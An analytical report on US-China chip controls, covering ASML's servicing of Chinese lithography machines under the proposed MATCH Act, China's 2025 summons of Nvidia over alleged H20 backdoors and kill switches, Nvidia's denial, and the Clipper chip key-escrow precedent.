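### What earlier cut-offs and substitutes suggest

Two Chinese memory makers have lost American service, with different results. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off Fujian Jinhua, which was still setting up its first factory. The American engineers left, its Taiwanese partner UMC suspended their joint work, and the project stalled within months. YMTC was already an established producer when American toolmakers withdrew their staff in October 2022, after new US rules. It kept making chips and later made more advanced ones. The text of the MATCH Act lists YMTC among the companies still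 trying to make advanced chips.

The contrast suggests that losing service does the most harm while a factory is installing and calibrating its equipment. Chinese technicians might keep a familiar machine running without ASML, but would find it much harder to commission a new one. This matters now because China is still building factories. Zhang (2026) reports in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* that Fouquet told investors in October 2026 that new Chinese factories should support demand in 2027 and beyond.

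YMTC's survival is weaker evidence for Fouquet's view than it appears, though. American firms mostly supply machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers, and Chinese companies such as AMEC and NAURA make competing etching and coating tools. Lithography has far fewer suppliers. YMTC also never lost all its foreign engineers at once, because Dutch and Japanese rules let ASML and Tokyo Electron keep working in Chinese factories after the Americans left. The bill's sponsors want to stop the two companies from providing this help.

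Fouquet did not say which brand would replace ASML. The 快科技 report of 21 November suggests Nikon and Canon of Japan, as well as Chinese firms, and says Nikon is courting Chinese customers and competing to sell refurbished machines and parts. Nikon is the most plausible foreign candidate because it already supplies some of China's immersion DUV machines, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. Canon does not make that type. But Japan would count as an allied supplier country under the bill, and the ban would apply to any company that serviced a covered machine. If the United States could enforce the ban against Japanese firms, Chinese chipmakers and local repair companies would have to do the servicing.

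Chinese technicians could probably do much of the servicing themselves. 快科技 reported in November that Chinese factories were speeding up work on local maintenance, while the ban was still a proposal. A technician can learn routine cleaning, part swaps and realignment by working alongside ASML's staff. Replacement lenses, precision stages and new software are much harder to get from anyone but ASML. A local firm could strip parts from second-hand machines, as an occupier of TSMC's factories might, but this would reduce the number of machines China has.

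A Chinese toolmaker that can build a complete immersion machine could presumably also make many of these parts. The same 快科技 article states that Shanghai Micro Electronics' machine for 28-nanometre chips passed its acceptance tests in 2025 and entered mass production in 2026, but it gives no source, production figure or customer. The bill's sponsors say that China cannot make such equipment itself, and ASML still expects strong Chinese demand, which would be surprising if good domestic machines were available in quantity. China may well have a working machine, but it probably cannot replace ASML's yet.

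Chinese chipmakers have also had time to prepare. Washington's campaign against ASML's servicing was public by September 2024, and the bill would give them another five to eight months after it became law. Its drafters clearly expected hoarding, because officials who grant the 90-day extension must explain how they have tried to prevent stockpiling of equipment. How quickly output would fall may depend most on China's stock of spare parts, the size of which is not public.

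Cutting off servicing would probably not stop China's simpler chip production for long. It would probably lower yields of advanced chips and delay new factories, perhaps for several years, while giving Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own parts and repair services and a guaranteed market for them. Whether the delay would justify this for Washington depends heavily on timing. A few years could matter a lot to a government that expects AI to transform military power soon, even if ASML never got its customers back.

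### ASML's commercial interest

China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. The share once reached 41%. The MATCH Act, a US bill, could put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

Service and upgrades bring in roughly a quarter of ASML's revenue. If China's share of that business matches its 20% share of total sales, service and upgrades there bring in about 5% of the company's revenue. This is less than ASML earns from new machines, but the income is steadier because customers need maintenance even in years when they buy no new machines. A customer that learned to manage without ASML's engineers might also be more willing to buy its next machine from another company.

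In October, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made much the same argument as Fouquet, telling reporters that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. Both men have an interest in the outcome, but that also gives them a reason to judge correctly how soon customers could replace ASML. American toolmakers have the opposite interest, because they have already lost this work and their Dutch and Japanese rivals have not. Fouquet said in 2024 that US restrictions were becoming more "economically motivated".

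The fall in China's share of ASML's revenue is poor evidence that Chinese buyers have lost trust in the company. Demand for AI chips has raised sales of ASML's most advanced machines elsewhere, which lowers China's share even if Chinese orders stay steady. Earlier Chinese purchases may also have been unusually high because buyers feared new export controls. So far, Chinese chipmakers seem to be preparing for ASML's departure while buying whatever it is still allowed to sell them.

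### Why withdrawing service would hurt EUV users more

An EUV customer could not prepare in the same way, because ASML has no rival whose engineers could take over. A DUV machine is easier to keep running, since it has no tin plasma to dirty its optics. DUV technology is also decades older, and many more people know how to maintain it.

This helps explain how ASML could reportedly assure the Dutch government in 2024 that it could disable the machines in Taiwan, while Fouquet insists that leaving China's factories would achieve little. Both statements suited ASML when it made them, but both could be true. Its power to disable a machine by withholding service is strongest where the customer has no alternative to ASML. That is much more true of TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which have EUV machines, than of SMIC, which has none.

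## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20 chip

Chinese buyers of AI chips depend less on Nvidia than TSMC does on ASML. Nvidia's GPUs are better than Chinese ones, but Huawei and other domestic firms sell processors that can do much of the same work. In July 2025 the Chinese government publicly suggested that Nvidia might be able to track and shut down the H20, a chip the company had designed for China. Over the next 16 months Beijing steered buyers away from several Nvidia chips, though it never showed that any of them had a kill switch.

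### A chip designed around the export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. Under those rules, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The H20 performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368, just under one of the thresholds, 2,400.

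Nvidia slowed the H20's calculations but not its memory, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. Fast memory matters a lot for inference, the work of running finished models, because a language model has to read a large part of its parameters for every word or word fragment it produces. The H20 was therefore poor for training new models but good for inference.

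Nvidia sold the H20 in China from late 2023 until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring an export licence for it. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the requirement as leverage in the US-China tariff dispute. *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reports that Nvidia estimated it could lose up to $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

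Washington relaxed its restrictions on the H20 in mid-July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Nvidia quickly ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC. US officials said the relaxation was meant to revive stalled negotiations with China, The Decoder reported. But China's commerce ministry denied asking for the chip's return, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

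### The notice of 31 July 2025

About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, summoned Nvidia and published a one-paragraph notice. The CAC began by stating that Nvidia's computing chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues", in Geopolitechs' translation. It cited calls by US lawmakers for exported advanced chips to include "tracking and location" features, and said experts in the American AI field had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

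The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting materials. The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Neither side has published what Nvidia submitted.

The notice cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Each has an article that lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk. These articles apply only loosely to Nvidia, because they mainly concern organisations that run networks or process data, and Nvidia was selling chips for others to use in that work. Another article of the Cybersecurity Law covers product defects, but the largest fine it allows for a company is 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

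When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it did not open a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been a greater threat to the company. A summons is not a penalty and can end without further action. The CAC opened a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other companies became wary of them too.

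Some accounts overstated the accusation. Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had asserted the H20 had a backdoor because tracking and shutdown technologies were "built into the chip". The official English report, China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), mentions only that the technologies "have matured". A company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product, and the CAC would not have needed to ask for an explanation if it had already found a backdoor.

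### The lawmakers and experts the CAC probably meant

Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) calls the CAC's wording an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton proposed the Senate version, according to DW, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the bill in the House.

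The White House had also just endorsed location verification for chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions as background Trump's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, under which officials would explore using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI hardware. A Chinese official could reasonably take "existing" to mean that some chips already on sale had such features.

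The experts are harder to identify because the CAC did not name them. Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* links the notice to a Reuters report of 5 May about a bill that Foster was planning. Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts agreed. He also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. The Reuters report is the best match for the CAC's wording because it combines tracking, shutdown and unnamed experts.

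Researchers had made similar points earlier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips* that AI chips already had much of the functionality needed to enforce rules on the chip itself. Petrie's firmware proposal dates from the same year. Both the report and the proposal described what engineers could build, not anything Nvidia had installed.

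The CAC has published no technical evidence, such as test results, code or internal documents, that the H20 contains a backdoor or a kill switch. Nobody else has publicly demonstrated one either. The chip could still contain one, because outsiders cannot fully inspect its hardware and firmware. Nvidia could probably also add a restriction later, since the H20 presumably accepts firmware signed by Nvidia, as the H100 does. That possibility is the strongest part of the Chinese case, but it would apply to almost any modern chip.

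### From warnings to halted production

On 21 July, before the summons, China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned in a post that some foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive jobs use domestic chips and operating systems.

American officials then gave the warnings more support. On 5 August, Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) quoted a senior US official on discussions of possible software or physical changes to chips to track their location better. According to Sun, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed the work and said no direct talks with Nvidia had yet taken place.

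The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* reports that on 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 unsafe and claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown". The account also made the unrelated complaint that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly.

The first report of instructions to buyers came two days later. According to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not describe a complete ban.

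Tencent said it had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s, according to an 18 August article listed in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). On 21 August, the American technology publication The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the chip. Nvidia said only that it constantly managed its supply chain to suit market conditions.

The Financial Times reported on 17 September that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made less powerful for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. The reported instruction, which the CAC did not announce publicly, was much firmer than the August guidance on the H20. Huang said on the day of the report that he was disappointed, and in October he said that Nvidia's share of China's market had fallen from 95% to zero.

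### Permission from both governments, and few chips

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed, which is more than six times the H20's, and has more memory than either chip. In January 2026 the US government changed its licensing policy to review applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Under the arrangement, the chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, and then to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

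Beijing seemed to accept the offer at first. On 28 January Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, mostly for a few large internet companies. In March Nvidia said it was restarting production for China. But the Global Times article *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) links to a headline in which an analyst said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

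On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, so American licensing was no longer the main obstacle for them. The January approvals evidently were not enough to let companies import the chips freely.

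That month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and it wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was thought to have American licences for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) noted that these chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them.

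By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales included all the stored chips, each would have cost only $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server was selling in China for about 2 million yuan, or roughly $35,000 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales to China, or the sources' figure was too high.

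On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the previous week, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits are an obvious reason, but Caixin also found the new management much more cautious about China, and Nvidia's board had just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

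Nvidia's outlook for the quarter that includes December assumes no revenue from data centre processor sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So in early December 2026, the United States still had a policy of licensing the H200, China had let in a small number, and Nvidia had no plans to send more.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than 14 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the latest quarter. But these orders may not become sales. Chinese buyers had also ordered the RTX Pro 6000D before the CAC reportedly made them cancel.

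### Market-share forecasts and what happened

Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, expected H20 sales to stay strong after the summons, especially to large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. He advised clients of The Asia Group, a consultancy, that a summons often leads to nothing more. His reading of the law was sensible, but his sales forecast was wrong. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in late October 2025, less than 1% of the $8 billion it had once estimated it could lose in a quarter.

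Bernstein, a brokerage firm, predicted that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 as Chinese chips improved. It also expected China to meet 55% of its own demand for AI chips by 2027, up from 17% in 2024.

Huang's claim of zero does not necessarily contradict Bernstein's forecast for 2025, because he was talking about new sales in the autumn and the forecast covered the whole year. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April, before the US licence requirement stopped the trade, so its share for the year may have been large even if it sold almost none at the end. Huang's starting point of 95% is much higher than Bernstein's 66% for 2024, and probably refers to the time before the export controls.

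Bernstein's forecast was less accurate about how Nvidia would lose its customers. The brokerage expected Chinese rivals to win them over as their chips improved, but the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. After it allowed sales again, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying. In 2026, sales depended more on import permission than on which chip a company preferred.

China is now a very small part of Nvidia's business. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data centre revenue in the same quarter. China provided about 13% of the company's total revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Data centre revenue still more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so losing China has done Nvidia little visible harm while demand elsewhere is so high.

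It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027, but Chinese chipmakers were not meeting demand in late 2026. By the end of October the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had passed 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies would not pay that much if they could get enough good domestic chips.

### Why Beijing acted

If Beijing was sincerely worried about remote disabling, it should have been strictest about sensitive uses and equally wary of every Nvidia chip with similar firmware. The August guidance fits the first prediction well, because it was strongest for government and national security work. Chen's sources close to the CAC also said the agency feared that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia's chips, and wanted to warn American chip companies. That fear about the future is easier to defend than the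 claim that the H20 already had a backdoor.

China's later treatment of the H200 fits less well with fears about security. The H200 belongs to the same Nvidia family as the H20 and passes through the United States on its way to China, which would give American agencies an extra chance to tamper with it. Beijing still let some of the largest internet companies have it. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures when Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres are even easier to cut off than those that own them. A government worried mainly about shutoffs would have had less reason to defend this access, though it might object to any new American restriction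 on principle.

A cautious government could still have good reason to allow American chips for training but not for inference. If someone disabled a company's chips during a training run, the company would lose time, whereas disabling the chips that run its products would immediately interrupt service to its customers. Beijing's reported preference for Chinese chips in inference would limit such interruptions.

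A government trying to help domestic chipmakers would likely show the same preference, blocking foreign chips where Chinese ones are good enough and letting in a few where they are not. Chinese processors could already do much inference work, but they could not match the H200's training capabilities. Beijing discouraged the weaker H20 and reportedly blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, but rationed the stronger H200. Protecting domestic chipmakers also explains why the limits continued for so long without any technical finding against Nvidia. If Beijing lets companies import millions of the weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, this explanation will look much less complete.

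If China were using the summons to bargain, it would apply pressure around the time of trade talks and ease it after getting something in return. The summons came days after talks in Stockholm, and Chen thought Beijing wanted to look like a buyer that could walk away. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry's threat over remote access came days before a meeting between Xi and Trump. But the two governments negotiate so often that many actions will fall near a meeting by chance. Bargaining may explain the date of the summons, but it does not explain why Beijing kept out most shipments of the far better chip Washington later offered, which was supposedly what China was bargaining for.

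In mid-July 2025 Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that this had contributed to the guidance against the H20. Geopolitechs also says Chinese scepticism rose sharply after Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the H20 outdated and said its return could slow Huawei's growth.

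The content of Lutnick's remarks may have mattered more than the insult. He had openly described a plan to keep China dependent on American chips, which gave Chinese officials a good argument for domestic ones even if they did not believe the H20 had a backdoor. Anger could explain a sudden reaction in the summer of 2025, but probably not import limits that were still in place in November 2026.

China's support for its own chipmakers best explains why the restrictions lasted, and fear of depending on the United States probably made that support easier to justify. The American proposals to track chips and shut them down help explain why the CAC acted when it did and what it accused Nvidia of. Nvidia would therefore probably have lost much of its Chinese business even if nobody in Washington had suggested adding controls to its chips, and only part of the loss can be attributed to distrust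 over remote disabling.

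## Nvidia's denial and its argument against kill switches

Nvidia's fullest public answer to the CAC was *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by the company's chief security officer, David Reber. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which is both a factual claim about the chips Nvidia sells and a policy claim about what chipmakers should build and what governments should require of them.

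Most of the post is about policy, and it gives no technical evidence for its factual claim that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, Reber seemed to be answering US lawmakers as well as China. Whether kill switches are a bad idea is a separate question from whether Nvidia's chips, including the H20, contain them, so neither claim proves the other.

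### The case against a built-in switch, and the replies

The most detailed reply to Nvidia is *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill of the same name. The group defends location checks but agrees with Nvidia in opposing kill switches. It claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only stops anyone from reading the bill as requiring one. Nvidia could still add a switch, and Congress could require one in a later law. Representative Bill Foster has wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as more complex to build than location checks. Reber's argument applies much better to Foster's idea than to location checks.

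Reber's main objection is that a kill switch would be a single point of failure. He lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that use Nvidia's GPUs, and a thief who stole the secret behind a universal switch could stop them all at once. If chips instead relied on a permission that expires, an attacker could halt honest customers' chips without stealing anything, by keeping the licence server offline for long enough.

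One reply is that Nvidia already holds such a secret, the key that signs its firmware. Anyone who stole it could write a release that halts a GPU. Nvidia accepts this risk because signed firmware has large benefits, so a switch would likewise have to do enough good to justify the extra danger. But an owner can usually guard against a bad firmware update by choosing when to install it and trying it on a few machines first. A switch that works against the owner's wishes can't allow this. Designers could limit the damage by giving each chip its own secret, or by requiring several organisations to approve any command.

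Reber also calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", assuming that attackers would eventually find and use them. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* gives a better example of this than any in his post. The US National Security Agency (NSA) paid the security company RSA $10 million to build Dual EC, a random number generator for encryption that had a hidden weakness, into some of its products. In 2015, malicious code in firewall products showed that intruders had turned Dual EC into their own spying tool. Investigators suspected that the intruders worked for China.

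Nvidia has lost secrets too. In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole data from the company, including two certificates for signing Windows drivers, and other criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. As far as anyone outside Nvidia knows, the thieves did not get the keys used to sign GPU firmware.

Supporters of chip rules answer that Dual EC was dangerous largely because customers did not know about the weakness. The Action Fund wants location checks to be documented, to run under the owner's control and to use secure channels that Nvidia already operates. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that software experts think such checks are possible without weakening a chip's security. Disclosure helps because outsiders can test a published design and owners can watch for misuse, but it does not protect the secret itself. Highly capable thieves would try to steal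 a secret that could stop thousands of AI chips.

Reber also assumes that nobody could repair a mistake. He describes a hardwired switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control", because engineers cannot rewrite a chip's circuits after selling it. His own examples weaken this a little, since they show that people can sometimes work around a flaw in hardware. He praises the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design that became public in 2018. Companies reduced the danger largely with software and firmware updates, which caused some loss of speed.

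The more direct reply is that a control need not be hardwired. The location check that the Action Fund favours would measure how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back, and Nvidia could add it with a software update. Petrie's licensing scheme would use firmware. But updatable controls give buyers another worry, because a later release could give a location check the ability to stop the chip. If the maker instead fixes the control in hardware, buyers know it will not change, but the maker cannot correct its mistakes. Reber's premise is therefore strongest against the switches that owners would find hardest to remove.

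He also warns that switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks, Washington can fight smuggling only by blocking shipments to whole regions, and American companies will lose sales as customers there look to China. With checks, the group says, Washington could safely allow more exports. This is a reasonable case for location checks, but it applies less well to a switch, because a data centre in the Gulf might agree to report where its chips are in return for better ones and still refuse to let a foreign company or government halt them.

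Finally, Reber distinguishes kill switches from features such as "find my phone" and remote wipe, which users choose and control. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. The distinction is a good one. The Action Fund quotes his line about user-controlled software to support location checks, but a check that the law requires is not optional, even if the owner runs the software.

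Nvidia has since moved away from this position. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) described the company's location software as an optional update. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the software had been largely opt-in until then. The requirement does not contradict Reber on kill switches, because Nvidia has not announced any power to stop those companies' chips.

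### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which he calls a "debacle". In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls when plugged in between a telephone and its handset. US officials feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed the Clipper chip as an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch to it by promising to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

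The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip system in April 1993. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes the policy as an incentive added to an existing restriction. American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a special licence to export them. Products with the Clipper chip would offer strong encryption and could be exported freely.

The government kept access through key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key. The two chips on a call encrypted and decrypted the conversation with a shared, temporary 80-bit session key. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), encrypted with a "family key" that all the chips shared. The block contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the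 session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was valid.

To listen to a call, investigators would record it and decrypt the LEAF with the family key, which gave them the serial number. With legal authorisation, they would take that number to the two agencies, and each would hand over its half of the unit key. Both halves were needed to form the full unit key, which unlocked the session key, which in turn unlocked the call.

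Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped people from using the encryption without giving the government its copy of the key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that passed its test. But it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the block contained the session key. It relied on the 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that this was too few to stop a user from sending a block that passed the test but gave investigators nothing useful, and still talking securely to people who followed the rules.

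Officials played this down. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that government researchers already knew users could defeat the access feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble". According to a 1994 report in the archive of EFF, a digital rights group, AT&T pointed out that Blaze had tested a prototype computer card, and that the user of a Clipper telephone could not get at the LEAF. That was a fair point about the telephones, but the government intended to sell the cards off the shelf for encrypting email and files.

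The flaw Blaze found in Clipper supports Reber's argument less than it first seems to. Reber writes that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. Blaze's flaw let users keep the encryption and escape the government's access, but it did not let outsiders listen to anyone's calls. The equivalent for a GPU would be a chip that its owner could keep running after someone had ordered it to stop. This suggests that a built-in control may fail against the people it is aimed at, which is a serious problem for supporters of switches but different from the danger Reber describes.

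Critics of the Clipper chip raised this danger in 1993, asking how the government would keep intruders out of the key database. The question was never answered, because hardly anyone used the system. AT&T was the only company to produce a full product with it, and the project was over by 1996.

The flaw would have made the product more appealing to a buyer who cared about privacy, so it can't explain the poor sales. People had objected to Clipper from the start. Criminals would avoid a system that the government had said it could decrypt, and other customers had little reason to pay for it. The chip cost about $16 to $26, according to CPO Magazine, and ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt data with software. The NSA had also kept the cipher secret, so outside experts could not test it in the normal way. Blaze's paper damaged the government's reason for promoting the chip,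 because the government could no longer count on decrypting the calls.

Clipper therefore supports Reber's premise about trust, but only for products that have good substitutes. A customer who disliked Clipper could use other encryption and lose very little, whereas a company that wants to train large AI models would give up much more by avoiding Nvidia.

### How far a decryption key resembles a kill switch

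Clipper's key escrow and a kill switch would both give someone other than the owner power over a sealed chip. Escrowed keys would let their holder decrypt the owner's communications, while a kill switch would let its holder disable the chip. In both cases the owner has to trust whoever holds the secret, and anyone who steals it gains the same power.

The target of a wiretap may never learn of it, and nobody can make a listener forget what was said. Someone who had recorded years of encrypted calls could also decrypt them all after stealing the keys. A kill switch works only from the moment someone uses it, and the owner notices that the machine has stopped, even if the cause is unclear. The holder of a switch would therefore find it harder to abuse in secret, and could often undo the harm with a second command. But a kill switch can hurt people immediately, as a wiretap rarely does, if the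 stopped machine is part of a hospital scanner or an air-traffic system.

Governments would probably also use a kill switch less often than escrowed wiretap keys. Police want wiretaps all the time, so the escrow agencies would have had to open their files for many investigators and cases, with a chance of error or corruption each time. A government might go years without ordering a shutdown, so the holders of the switch's secret could keep it offline and require several approvals to use it. This advantage disappears if the switch depends on expiring permissions, because someone has to sign new ones constantly.

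The Action Fund lists three differences between Clipper and a location check: the check needs no new hardware, cannot read data, and would be an open process that companies run themselves. All three points are sound for location checks, but only the one about reading data clearly holds for a kill switch. A switch that a determined owner could not remove would probably need hardware support, and a government would want at least some say over when to use it.

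The comparison with Clipper is a useful warning about secret designs and about relying on customers to accept a control aimed at them. But it offers little evidence on whether hackers would take over a kill switch. The Dual EC case is more relevant to that concern, although it too involved spying.

### Whether anyone can check the denial

Nvidia already has a lot of influence over GPUs it has sold, and much of that influence is publicly known. Besides the signed firmware, it supplies the driver, the software that other programs use to send work to the GPU. In February 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver for the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, would detect when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its mining speed by about half. The company said the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to enforce the limit. A few weeks later, it accidentally released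 a test driver that lifted the limit on some cards.

The mining limit shows that Nvidia can make a GPU recognise a particular kind of work and slow it down. It was not a remote kill switch, because it needed no command from outside and Nvidia disclosed it before the card went on sale.

Nvidia's paid software for sharing a GPU among virtual machines comes closer to a kill switch, because it slows those machines when a licence lapses. It counts as one under a broad definition, even though Nvidia documents the slowdown, applies it only to customers who choose that software and leaves the GPU itself intact. Reber's denial is therefore most plausible if it means only that Nvidia has not built a function into its chips that lets it stop them remotely without the owner's agreement.

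Outside experts could test parts of that narrower claim. A data centre GPU normally reaches the internet through its server, so a buyer can record the traffic and look for unexplained messages. If a GPU works for a year with no outside connection, it evidently did not need Nvidia's permission during that year. Experts can also read the firmware, as Dragon Sector did with the Polish trains' software, and finding a disabling function there would be strong evidence against the claim.

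A test that finds nothing proves much less. Suppose a hidden switch responds only to one secret 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all, so the chip would behave perfectly in every realistic test. Blaze's work on Clipper shows the same limit. He ran all his experiments through the card's normal interface, and he learned a good deal about the access feature because the government had announced it. He could not have learned from those experiments whether the card had another feature that nobody had disclosed.

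Nvidia could show its source code to inspectors, who would then have to confirm that it produces exactly the firmware that customers receive. Attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and the software it is running, would help to show that a particular GPU had that version installed, but not that the version is harmless. The circuits are even harder to inspect, because the H100 has 80 billion transistors and a hidden trigger might need only a few thousand. Inspectors can photograph a chip layer by layer, but this destroys it, and they would learn little about the next one off the production line.

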